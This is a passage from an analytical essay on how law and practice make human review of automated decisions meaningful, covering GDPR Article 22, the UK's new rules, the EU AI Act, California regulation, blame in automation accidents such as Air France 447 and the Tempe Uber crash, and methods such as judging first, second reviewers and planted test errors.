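In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes much of the package, objected that the proposal would replace Article 22's ban with a general permission subject to conditions. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, seems to have resisted this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text that no longer appeared to include the change to Article 22's structure.

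A smaller change survived at least until 21 May, the date of the Council of the EU's draft *Digital Omnibus* (2026). The draft again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but adds that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it. Without this clarification, an applicant can argue that a bank doesn't need to automate loan decisions, since bank employees made them for generations. The clarification would let the bank rely on the contract exception and offer a human review to anyone who asked, so it would have less reason to pretend that an employee had decided.

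On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced that it had agreed a negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament will begin only once the Parliament has settled its own position, according to the Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. On 10 November, the law firm Lewis Silkin still described the text as a proposal (*Digital Rulebook*, 2026), so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

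### Britain lets organisations choose

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the result as a more permissive system built around safeguards. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

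Article 22A also settles the argument about "solely" by defining a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The UK regulator, the ICO, says this only confirms its existing guidance. The ICO's test is whether a person can exercise real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it.

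Under the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should understand the system's logic and limitations and take into account the data behind the decision. She should do so for every person, because spot checks leave the other decisions unreviewed. The organisation should record what she did. Typing in the data doesn't count as involvement in the decision, so Polish counsellors couldn't have met this test just by filling in two thirds of the questionnaire. Their power to change the profile would have counted only if they had really considered using it.

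The guidance may also leave a gap. The ICO says that a program isn't taking a decision of its own if it only applies a rule a person has already set, and gives the example of a business that has chosen which payment cards to accept. But an insurer could say the same of a program that, like Cigna's, compares diagnoses with a fixed list, and argue that its staff took the decision when they wrote the list. The ICO would have a good reply, since it also says that designing a system doesn't count as involvement in individual decisions, but the two statements are hard to reconcile.

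The guidance may still be a draft. The consultation was due to end on 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*, and in August the law firm Edwin Coe still expected a final version later that year. A statutory code of practice is due to follow.

The new law changes what an employer gains from claiming human review. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and a proper review takes three minutes each, or 50 hours. If the employer openly automates the decision and rejects 900 people, and 2% of them ask for a human to intervene, it has 18 cases to examine. At 20 minutes each, these take six hours. Those 18 people get a much closer look than a three-minute review would give them, but the other 882 get no human review. An employer that claims to review everyone while its managers only glance at low scorers, as the ICO found in practice,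 avoids both the 50 hours of full review and the six hours of handling requests.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. An organisation can't avoid the Act's other duties simply by showing that a person made the final decision.

Article 14 applies to providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their own name. They must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware that they may be prone to automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

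Awareness may not achieve much. In the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment, the discriminatory program influenced participants' choices despite an explicit warning.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act applies to deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. They must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. The Act doesn't set a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload, so a regulator who objected to an impossible workload would probably have to argue that time is part of "support".

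The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of false matches, and their errors are independent, only 9% of false matches get past both. If the second reviewer copies the first, the figure stays at 30%, so the added protection depends on the reviews being separate. Requiring two confirmations also means rejecting more true matches. If each reviewer correctly confirms 90% of them, again independently, the pair confirms only 81%. EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users.

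These duties do not yet apply to most of the systems they cover. Two Society for Computers & Law articles describe the delay. *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports a deal in May on fixed dates, and *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the AI part of the package was adopted on 29 June. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates apply from 2 August 2028. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks legislation, lists the duty to inform people among the provisions affected. Courts will therefore not have to decide what "support" means in Article 26 for some time.

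### Two Californian rules

California's privacy regulator has issued regulations on technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, jobs and healthcare. Businesses that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. They must give people notice and access to information about how the technology is used, and usually let them opt out. They don't have to offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision.

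A business can avoid these duties if a human is sufficiently involved in the decision. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision, must review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. An earlier draft of the rules also covered technology that substantially helped people to decide. The regulator dropped that provision in 2025, so businesses now have more to gain from having a human reviewer.

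The other rule makes human review compulsory. Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has prohibited health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional who is competent in the specific clinical issues may make that decision, and they must review and consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. An insurer whose doctors signed batches of such denials without opening the files, as former employees say Cigna's did, would struggle to comply. But state insurance laws like this one generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, as many large American employers do.

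The insurance law requires the reviewer to understand the medicine, whereas the ICO and California's privacy regulator mainly want her to understand the program. A caseworker could explain exactly how the program calculated a score without knowing whether the score was right about the person whose case she was reviewing.

### Ten seconds per case

A hypothetical bank employee reviews loan refusals proposed by a scoring program. She is well trained and can reverse any refusal with one click, but she has ten seconds per case, and reading an applicant's file properly would take three minutes. The equivalent example for the insurance law is a doctor who has ten seconds to review a medical record of similar length.

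| Rule | What the reviewer needs | What she must examine | If the review falls short | Ten seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, under the 2018 guidelines | Authority and competence | All the relevant data | Ban applies, with exceptions | Probably not enough |
| SCHUFA judgment | No test of the reviewer | No test of the review | Scoring can itself fall under Article 22 | Depends on how strongly the bank relies on the score |
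| Amsterdam ruling on Uber | Qualifications the company can show | Enough to make her role more than symbolic | Article 22 applies | Probably not enough |
| UK Article 22A, under the ICO's draft guidance | Influence, authority, discretion and competence | The relevant data, for every person | Safeguards apply | Probably not enough |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence, training, authority and support | No set list for each case | Provider or deployer may breach the Act | Possibly enough |
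| California's privacy rules | Authority and the ability to interpret the output | The output and other relevant information | Notice, access and opt-out or appeal | Probably not enough |
| California's insurance law | A licence and clinical competence | Recommendation, history and circumstances | The denial is unlawful | Not enough |

The reviewer's authority to override the system satisfies part of almost every test, but it isn't enough where the rule also requires her to consider the evidence. The outcome is most doubtful under the AI Act. The provider has built a working override button and the bank has appointed a trained person to use it, so both could claim to comply. A regulator could reply that oversight isn't effective if nobody has time to carry it out. That seems the better reading of Article 14's purpose, but no court has confirmed it yet.

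The results would be different for simpler cases. Ten seconds is plenty when one fact settles the matter, such as the applicant being too young to borrow. No rule in the table sets a minimum review time, and reviewers could easily meet a fixed minimum by leaving files open on the screen.

None of these rules requires a review to improve decisions for it to count. The EDPS, in a paper that expressly avoids legal interpretation, defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves a system's decisions. A diligent reviewer who introduces more errors than she corrects would not meet that definition, but she could still pass the legal tests.

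The opposite can happen too. Suppose the bank employee is free to divide her time as she likes. She could spend three minutes on each of the 5% of cases that look most doubtful and one second on each of the rest, still averaging about ten seconds per case. If she is good at spotting doubtful cases, she would probably catch more errors this way than by spending ten seconds on every case. Under the ICO's draft guidance, however, the other 95% of applicants would have received solely automated decisions, and the bank would owe each of them the safeguards.

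## Who is blamed when a reviewer misses a machine's error?

A human reviewer stands between the machine and the person it harms, so she is an obvious person to blame when the machine is wrong. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure she had limited control over. This protects the technology and the people who designed and managed it, even if nobody intended it to.

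Elish writes about how the public, mainly in the United States, assigns blame, and leaves legal liability aside. But she expects public perceptions to influence official reports and the law, and legal outcomes are easier to check than perceptions.

### Air France Flight 447

One of Elish's main cases is the Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris that crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Computers on the Airbus A330 normally override any move by the pilots that would make the plane stall, or lose lift because the wings meet the air too steeply. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot stopped working, and the plane switched to a mode without that protection. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, but pilots recover from a stall by pushing it down.

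The cockpit's design made the pilot's mistake harder to notice. The pilots couldn't feel each other's movements through the controls, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The nose rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and turned off the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

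French investigators blamed several factors, including the system's feedback and the crew's training and responses. American news reports led with the pilots' confusion. They mentioned only later that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane. Elish also criticises how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so by that standard only the crew had failed. But she accepts that the pilots had enough information to react, so the crew's mistakes were part of the cause.

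In 2023 a French court acquitted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. The court found errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In May 2026 an appeal court convicted both companies and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. Prosecutors had concentrated on poor training and the failure to follow up earlier sensor faults, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, and the two fines together come to just under €2,000 per death. Both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court.

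The court therefore moved the blame from the crew to the companies, but this took 17 years. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a widely reported accident. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The public didn't hear about the overdoses until nearly two years after the first one. By then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and newspapers blamed the computer.

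### A conviction in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over if the automated driving failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

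The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could only make a crash less severe, so the company relied on Vasquez to act. She had looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again with about one second left.

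The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had turned off Volvo's emergency braking. It had also stopped putting a second operator in the car, less than five months before the crash according to Fortune (2019). It could check recordings of its operators but rarely did.

Polk (2019), the prosecutor of another Arizona county, reviewed the case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber. She found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part, but gave no reasons in her letter. Meyer (2019) reports that Uber did settle with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup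 driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

The outcome fits Elish's description, but Vasquez may have had more control than the term suggests. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. It also called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which Uber had done too little to prevent. She could have braked at any moment, but Uber relied on one person to stay alert while the car did all the driving.

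### A verdict against Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided the blame for a fatal crash. In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system on. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph while he bent down to look for a dropped phone (Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)). It hit a parked SUV, and Naibel Benavides Leon died.

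In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot and ordered it to pay $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to CBT News' *Judge rejects Tesla's appeal in $243 million Autopilot fatality case*. If the $43 million is Tesla's 33% share, the jury valued the whole loss at about $130 million. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* quotes Tesla's complaint that the plaintiffs were "blaming the car when the driver – from day one – admitted and accepted responsibility".

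The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, says the verdict would create a duty to adopt non-standard safety features. The appeal was still pending in summer 2026.

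### Why the outcomes differed

Much of the difference between Tempe and Key Largo comes from one being a criminal case and the other a civil one. A prosecutor chooses whom to charge and has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the court can convict one person without deciding how much anyone else was to blame. In a civil trial, the victims choose whom to sue and only have to show that their account is more likely true than not. They have good reason to sue a company that can pay, and the jury can divide responsibility by percentages. Uber settled with the family, so no jury decided its share. If the family's claim had gone to trial, the result might have been much like the Tesla verdict.

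The two drivers also had different roles, since Uber employed Vasquez to watch the road, while McGee was a customer. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 Tesla video that told viewers the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" and the car was driving itself. The footage later turned out to be staged. A company can't easily put all the blame on a customer for not watching the road if it has told customers they don't need to.

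The French convictions show that criminal courts can also hold companies responsible. But the pilots in that case had died, so prosecutors couldn't charge them instead. Prosecutors in Tempe had a living operator and a video of her looking down. We can't infer from three famous cases how often operators are blamed.

### What mock jurors think

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues that changed what the machine did and kept everything else the same. They asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in a case where a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The case had five versions, which differed in whether an AI had also examined the image and whether its finding matched the radiologist's.

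Jurors blamed the radiologist more if the AI had found the abnormality. AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, says 72.9% found against the radiologist in this situation, though the figure may cover only one of the two illnesses. Bernstein warns that missing something the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. According to Penn State, jurors were less likely to find the radiologist liable if the AI had also missed the abnormality, or if they knew the AI's error rates.

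It can be reasonable to judge someone more harshly for ignoring a correct warning, because the warning gave her a reason to look again. But it also matters how many of the warnings are false alarms. Suppose an AI examines 1,000 scans, ten of which show a bleed, and flags nine of the bleeds along with 50 healthy scans. Then 50 of its 59 warnings, or about 85%, are false alarms. A radiologist doing her job properly has to dismiss most of them, but jurors hear only about the one she was wrong to dismiss.

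In a follow-up study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors read about another radiologist who made a mistake while working with AI. Nearly 75% thought he had failed in his duty of care when he read the scan once, but 53% thought so when he read it twice. He reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions. Extra effort is some evidence of care, but a hospital could also add a second reading mainly to look better in court.

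### Feeling responsible

Reviewers' own sense of responsibility is separate from the blame other people place on them. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people watch ten short videos from an autonomous delivery drone. In each, the drone got into trouble, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI blocked any it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available. In the last video every action led to a crash, so all participants experienced at least one failure.

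People with only one option felt less responsible for a crash than those with a choice. They also felt they had understood less and contributed less to the outcome. Whether people had two, four or six options made no significant difference. Participants with one option didn't hold the AI's developer more responsible, so some of the responsibility seemed to disappear.

People with one option also made the best decisions, because the AI had chosen for them. Adding a second option restored the feeling of responsibility but removed the gain in accuracy. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this feeling by offering a choice that only looks real. Their participants could reject every action but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing wouldn't have saved the drone. The participants were not experts, and no real drone could crash, so people in a control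 room may feel differently.

### Why agreeing can be safer

People may blame a reviewer for overriding a machine that was right or for following one that was wrong. If they judge the first mistake more harshly, she can protect herself by agreeing with the machine. The Polish counsellors who feared repercussions if they changed a profile had a similar incentive.

Suppose a child protection worker disagrees with a program about whether a child is in danger, and believes she is right with probability p. Suppose also that she has a 75% chance of being blamed if she overrides the program and is wrong, and a 50% chance if she follows it and it is wrong. Her overall chance of being blamed is then 0.75(1 − p) if she overrides it and 0.5p if she follows it, so overriding is safer for her only if p is above 60%. If both mistakes are equally harmful, she should override whenever p is above 50%. At 55%,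 overriding is better for the child but makes her more likely to be blamed. If the chances of blame were 80% and 20%, overriding would be safer for her only if p were above 80%.

The radiology experiments support this only in part, because they tested only missed illnesses. When an AI flags a scan, agreeing is safer for the radiologist, since an unnecessary second test rarely leads to a lawsuit. When the AI finds nothing but she is suspicious, she can protect herself by ordering the test anyway. Fear of blame would make her more likely to follow the AI when it flags a scan than when it finds nothing. The problem is probably worse in child protection or parole, where a mistake in either direction can do serious harm.

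### When the operator is at fault

These grounds do not excuse every operator. A reviewer who will never face consequences may stop looking, and some lapses are the reviewer's own fault. Phone records showed that Vasquez was streaming a television show during the drive. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyers said that the show was playing on another phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a messaging program Uber employees used for work. If so, Uber may have contributed to her distraction, but she could still have waited to check the program until the car was parked. The jury in Florida held McGee mainly responsible, and he had chosen to reach for his phone while driving at 62 mph.

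### Dividing responsibility by control

An alternative is to make each party answer for what it controlled. In 1974 the aviation safety expert Jerome Lederer proposed replacing the label "pilot error" with categories such as error caused by an aircraft's design, by ignorance or by deliberate bad practice. Elish suggests rethinking certification so that it covers how people and software work together. The NTSB's findings on Tempe can be sorted in a similar way:

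| What contributed to the crash | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Software that couldn't classify the pedestrian correctly | Uber |
| Volvo's emergency braking turned off | Uber |
| One operator instead of two | Uber |
| Few checks on whether operators were paying attention | Uber |
| Looking away from the road | Vasquez |
| Crossing outside a crosswalk | Herzberg |
| Little oversight of testing | Arizona's transport department |

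Uber controlled the design and the workload, so on this approach it would carry a large share of the blame even though Vasquez's lapse was serious. The size of that share can't be worked out from the table. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe, and Volvo's braking might have done so too. When several precautions could each have prevented the same death, nobody can measure each party's share, so a percentage like Tesla's 33% is a judgment about fairness.

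The division of blame should also reflect who controls the information. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with students. The tutors wrote feedback on its mistakes but were unsure whether it made any difference. The lecturer had used the feedback to update the assistant only once, so the tutors had little influence over what it told students the following week. It would be unfair to hold them responsible for an error they had already reported.

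Dividing responsibility can also weaken each party's reason to be careful. If a company always pays a third of the damage, a precaution that would prevent $3 million of harm saves it only $1 million, so the company has no financial reason to spend $2 million on it. Punitive damages can make up the difference. Without them Tesla would owe $43 million, about a third of the loss, while the full award is nearly twice the loss. A rule that freed a company from liability if it had taken reasonable care would also give it a strong reason to take that care, but a court would then have to decide how much rest, time and information a reviewer needs.

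## What makes review more than a signature?

A reviewer with enough rest, time and information may still accept a wrong answer because she saw it before forming her own view. One remedy is to hide the program's answer until she has recorded hers, much as German law requires lay judges to vote before the professional judge. Psychologists call such devices *cognitive forcing functions* because they interrupt quick acceptance and push people to think the problem through.

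### Judging first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs in an online experiment with 199 Americans. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI suggested answers with explanations, but its suggestions were wrong for a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the suggestions at once, while the forcing designs made others answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them.

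| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy on the meals the AI got wrong, though people did even better on those meals without any AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have done worse on the meals the AI got right. The figures imply that they scored about 67% on those meals with forcing, compared with 72% when they saw the AI's suggestion at once. If those rates held for a program that was wrong only 5% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy from about 69% to 65%. This is a rough estimate, because the five-point gap may be due to chance and people might treat a better program differently.

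The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't specifically support having people judge first. Later tests of judging first have had conflicting results. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments. In the first, 150 people in Spain judged three defendants from witness statements, with advice from an AI that was wrong about the last one. Across both experiments, wrong advice reduced accuracy most when people saw it before judging. This is partly inevitable, because advice can't influence a judgment made before it arrives. In an office, the final decision depends on whether the reviewer keeps her answer after seeing the advice, and the doctors who judged first in the heart-sound trial often changed theirs.

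*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias among 373 participants. The methods worked least well for people who don't enjoy demanding mental work. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles language models play in decisions, cites findings that forcing can even make automation bias worse.

Perhaps forcing people to think more helps only those who know enough to make use of the extra thought. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticises these designs for still explaining only the machine's own recommendation, and proposes building the support around the person's hypotheses instead. A doctor who suspected pneumonia would then see the evidence for and against it, whatever the program favoured.

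If the reviewer decides before she sees the program's answer, she has to do the whole task herself, which uses up most of the time the program was meant to save. But the employer can then record how often she abandons her own answer for the program's. The European Data Protection Supervisor suggests asking for a prior decision to detect automation bias in work that isn't urgent. An employer could do this for only a few cases a week.

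### Reasons for agreeing

Polish job centres required counsellors to give reasons only when they changed the automated result, which gave counsellors an incentive to agree with it. The centres could have removed that incentive by asking for reasons in every case or in none.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists giving reasons for accepting or rejecting advice among the methods that have reduced overreliance, and adds that users often found the most effective methods frustrating. The benefit may be modest, because in the greenhouse gas experiment extra typing for each rejection made people reject less often but hardly changed their accuracy. Asking for reasons for both accepting and rejecting should therefore make people more willing to reject than the Polish rule did, but it won't necessarily help them reject the right cases.

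Explaining every decision would also take the average Polish counsellor, who is responsible for 234 unemployed people, nearly eight hours at two minutes per explanation. Explaining only the one or two profiles she changed would take about three minutes. If she had to explain them all, she would probably soon start pasting in a stock sentence. Under a less demanding rule, she would explain a random tenth of her approvals, chosen after she had made them. That would take about 47 minutes, and since she couldn't predict which approvals she would have to explain, she would have some reason to look at them all.

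### Explanations from the program

A program's explanation of a bad answer often makes the answer more convincing, though many designers hope it will help a reviewer spot the mistake. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

A program that cites page 14 of a medical record meets that condition, because the reviewer can read that page. A list of the factors behind a credit score usually doesn't, because the reviewer can confirm that the applicant has two other loans, but not whether the program gave them the right weight or whether he will repay.

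Language models make this harder because they can produce fluent reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. *Who Does What?* cites research by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led users to overestimate a language model's accuracy. Breaking the work into pieces seems more promising. According to *AI Watchdog*, people were better able to check and correct a data analysis when the software divided it into steps and assumptions they could edit.

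An agency can also choose a simpler program. The EDPS reports that many scholars recommend decision trees or written rules for high-stakes decisions, because a reviewer can follow them from start to finish. She could see that the program had applied the wrong rule, but she might not see that the rule itself predicted badly. The simpler program's predictions may also be less accurate.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends displaying a confidence score with each output. In the meal experiment, some participants saw the AI's confidence whenever it was low, but they did no better than those who saw only the AI's explanation. A confidence score also can't help reviewers catch errors that a program makes with high confidence.

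### A second reviewer

Under the "four-eyes principle", a second person must check important decisions. The EDPS describes two versions. In the sequential version, one person decides and the other confirms or challenges the decision. In the parallel version, both decide without knowing the other's view. The parallel version better prevents one reviewer from copying the other, but both may still follow the program's answer if they have seen it.

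Each reviewer may also check less carefully because the other is there. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 60% of errors. Two who work just as hard, and independently, catch 84% between them. If each counts on the other and catches only 35%, together they catch 58%, slightly fewer than the single reviewer, with twice the staff. Aghion and Tirole's partners, who leave the checking to each other, have the same problem. The EDPS recommends a second reviewer for high-stakes decisions but gives no figures on the size of this effect.

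Parallel review also allows an estimate of how many errors both people missed. Suppose Anna finds 30 errors in a batch and Ben finds 24, including 18 that Anna found. Ben has found 60% of Anna's errors. If he also finds 60% of all errors, his 24 imply a total of 40. Together they have found 36, so about four are left. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate is too low if some errors are so hard to spot that both people tend to miss them, as they would if the file itself were wrong.

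Someone also has to settle disagreements between reviewers. The EDPS checklist includes a documented tie-breaker and a record of how often reviewers agree. If two reviewers agree on every case for a year, both may be excellent, or one may no longer be examining the cases.

### Planting known errors

An employer could try to keep reviewers attentive by holding them accountable for their accuracy, but it would need a way to measure that accuracy. The EDPS checklist suggests tracking override frequency and the error detection rate. Override frequency would be a bad target because a reviewer could meet it by changing decisions at random. The error detection rate is much better, but the employer can't calculate it without knowing which decisions were wrong.

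In airport security, threat image projection software tests screeners by inserting pictures of fictional weapons and other threats into the X-ray images they are watching. The screener doesn't know when one will appear, and she learns straight away whether she caught it. The EDPS checklist recommends a similar test for automated decisions, in which managers record how accurately and quickly operators respond. Anthropic used much the same method to find out whether its paid testers noticed dangerous commands.

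Suppose an agency's reviewers handle 20,000 automated decisions a year, and the agency mixes in 200 cases with planted errors. The reviewers catch 130 of these, or 65%. They also find 390 real errors, which a senior colleague confirms. If they catch real errors at the same rate, there were about 390 ÷ 0.65 = 600 real errors, and they missed 210. Because of chance alone, the true detection rate could easily be anywhere from 58% to 71%, which would put the number missed between about 160 and 280. With only 20 planted errors, 13 of them caught, the rate could be anywhere from 43% to 82%, a range too wide to be much use.

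The bigger risk is planting the wrong kind of errors. In the greenhouse gas experiment, people caught 82% of spelling errors but only 31% of errors that required subject knowledge. If the agency planted only swapped digits and its reviewers caught 82% of them, it would estimate that the reviewers had missed about 86 real errors in addition to the 390 they caught. If the real errors were of the harder type and reviewers caught only 31% of them, they would have missed about 870. The planted cases should therefore copy mistakes the program has made, which the agency can learn only by examining some of the program's decisions closely.

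It should also plant cases it knows were decided correctly. If reviewers wrongly change even 1% of the 19,400 correct decisions, they introduce 194 errors, which cancels about half the benefit of the 390 corrections.

Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. If the program makes 20 mistakes a year, planting 200 more gives a reviewer 220 to find. The EDPS says that people become less vigilant when failures are rare and that threat image projection counteracts this, but it doesn't say by how much.

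Reviewers spend paid time on cases that don't exist, and the agency must make sure that no fictional decision reaches a real person. Staff may learn to recognise the fakes, perhaps because the names are odd or the files too tidy, and the measured rate would then overstate how well they review real cases. The method also needs cases with a definite right answer, which rules out many sentencing decisions.

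### Reading fewer cases properly

A reviewer could read a few cases thoroughly instead of glancing at every one. Suppose a benefits office makes 1,000 automated decisions a week, 50 of them wrong, and a quarter of the errors are among the 50 decisions with the lowest confidence scores. Suppose also that a one-minute review catches 20% of the errors in the cases it covers, and a twenty-minute review catches 90%. Spending one minute on every case would catch 10 errors, while spending twenty minutes on each of the 50 low-confidence cases would take the same total time and catch about 11.

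| What the office reviews | Hours a week | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Every case for one minute | 17 | 10 |
| Every case for twenty minutes | 333 | 45 |
| A random 10% for twenty minutes each | 33 | 4 or 5 |
| 50 random cases for twenty minutes each | 17 | 2 |
| The 50 most doubtful cases for twenty minutes each | 17 | 11 |

In the same 17 hours, reading the doubtful cases corrects about as many errors as glancing at every case for a minute, while reading a random sample corrects very few. The comparison doesn't count correct decisions that reviewers wrongly change. Counting them would probably lower the result most for the one-minute reviews.

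The random sample is still worth some of those hours, because it lets the office estimate how often the program is wrong. After three months, 650 close readings would give an estimate accurate to within about two percentage points. The readings might also reveal a common cause of the errors. If one faulty rule produced 20 of the 50 weekly errors, correcting it would do more good than any of the 17-hour plans.

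The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate. The EDPS's 2025 report warns that sampling usually finds mistakes after they have done harm, and that people outside the sample may never learn of mistakes in their own cases. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the program's confidence is low, and covering different groups in the sample. Sampling also raises a legal difficulty, because under the ICO's draft guidance the unread cases would count as solely automated.

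Reviewers can't always choose well which decisions to check. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better when they looked for points the AI had wrongly awarded, concentrated on borderline grades, or picked answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark. The first two methods are sensible ways to find errors, but picking easy and enjoyable answers benefits the reviewer more than the student.

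### Time, authority and a reason to care

Most of these methods fail if the reviewer has no time to use them or gets into trouble for disagreeing. Under the EDPS checklist, employers should set a maximum workload for each shift, rotate staff between tasks and give them breaks after distressing decisions. Operators should also have "stop-the-line" authority to halt the whole system, without risk of reprisal, if they suspect a wider fault. The Polish counsellors, by contrast, could only change one profile at a time.

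These protections cost money, and an agency that bought its program to cut staff may not want to pay for them. A reviewer who can halt the system could also stop benefit payments to thousands of people on a mistaken suspicion, so the agency needs someone who can quickly restart them.

According to the EDPS, research has found that people show less automation bias if they see the program fail during training. Green cites other work showing that training can reduce the bias but not eliminate it. He thinks the difficulty lies in the job itself, since agencies ask staff to find mistakes in a program that was adopted because it predicts better than they do.

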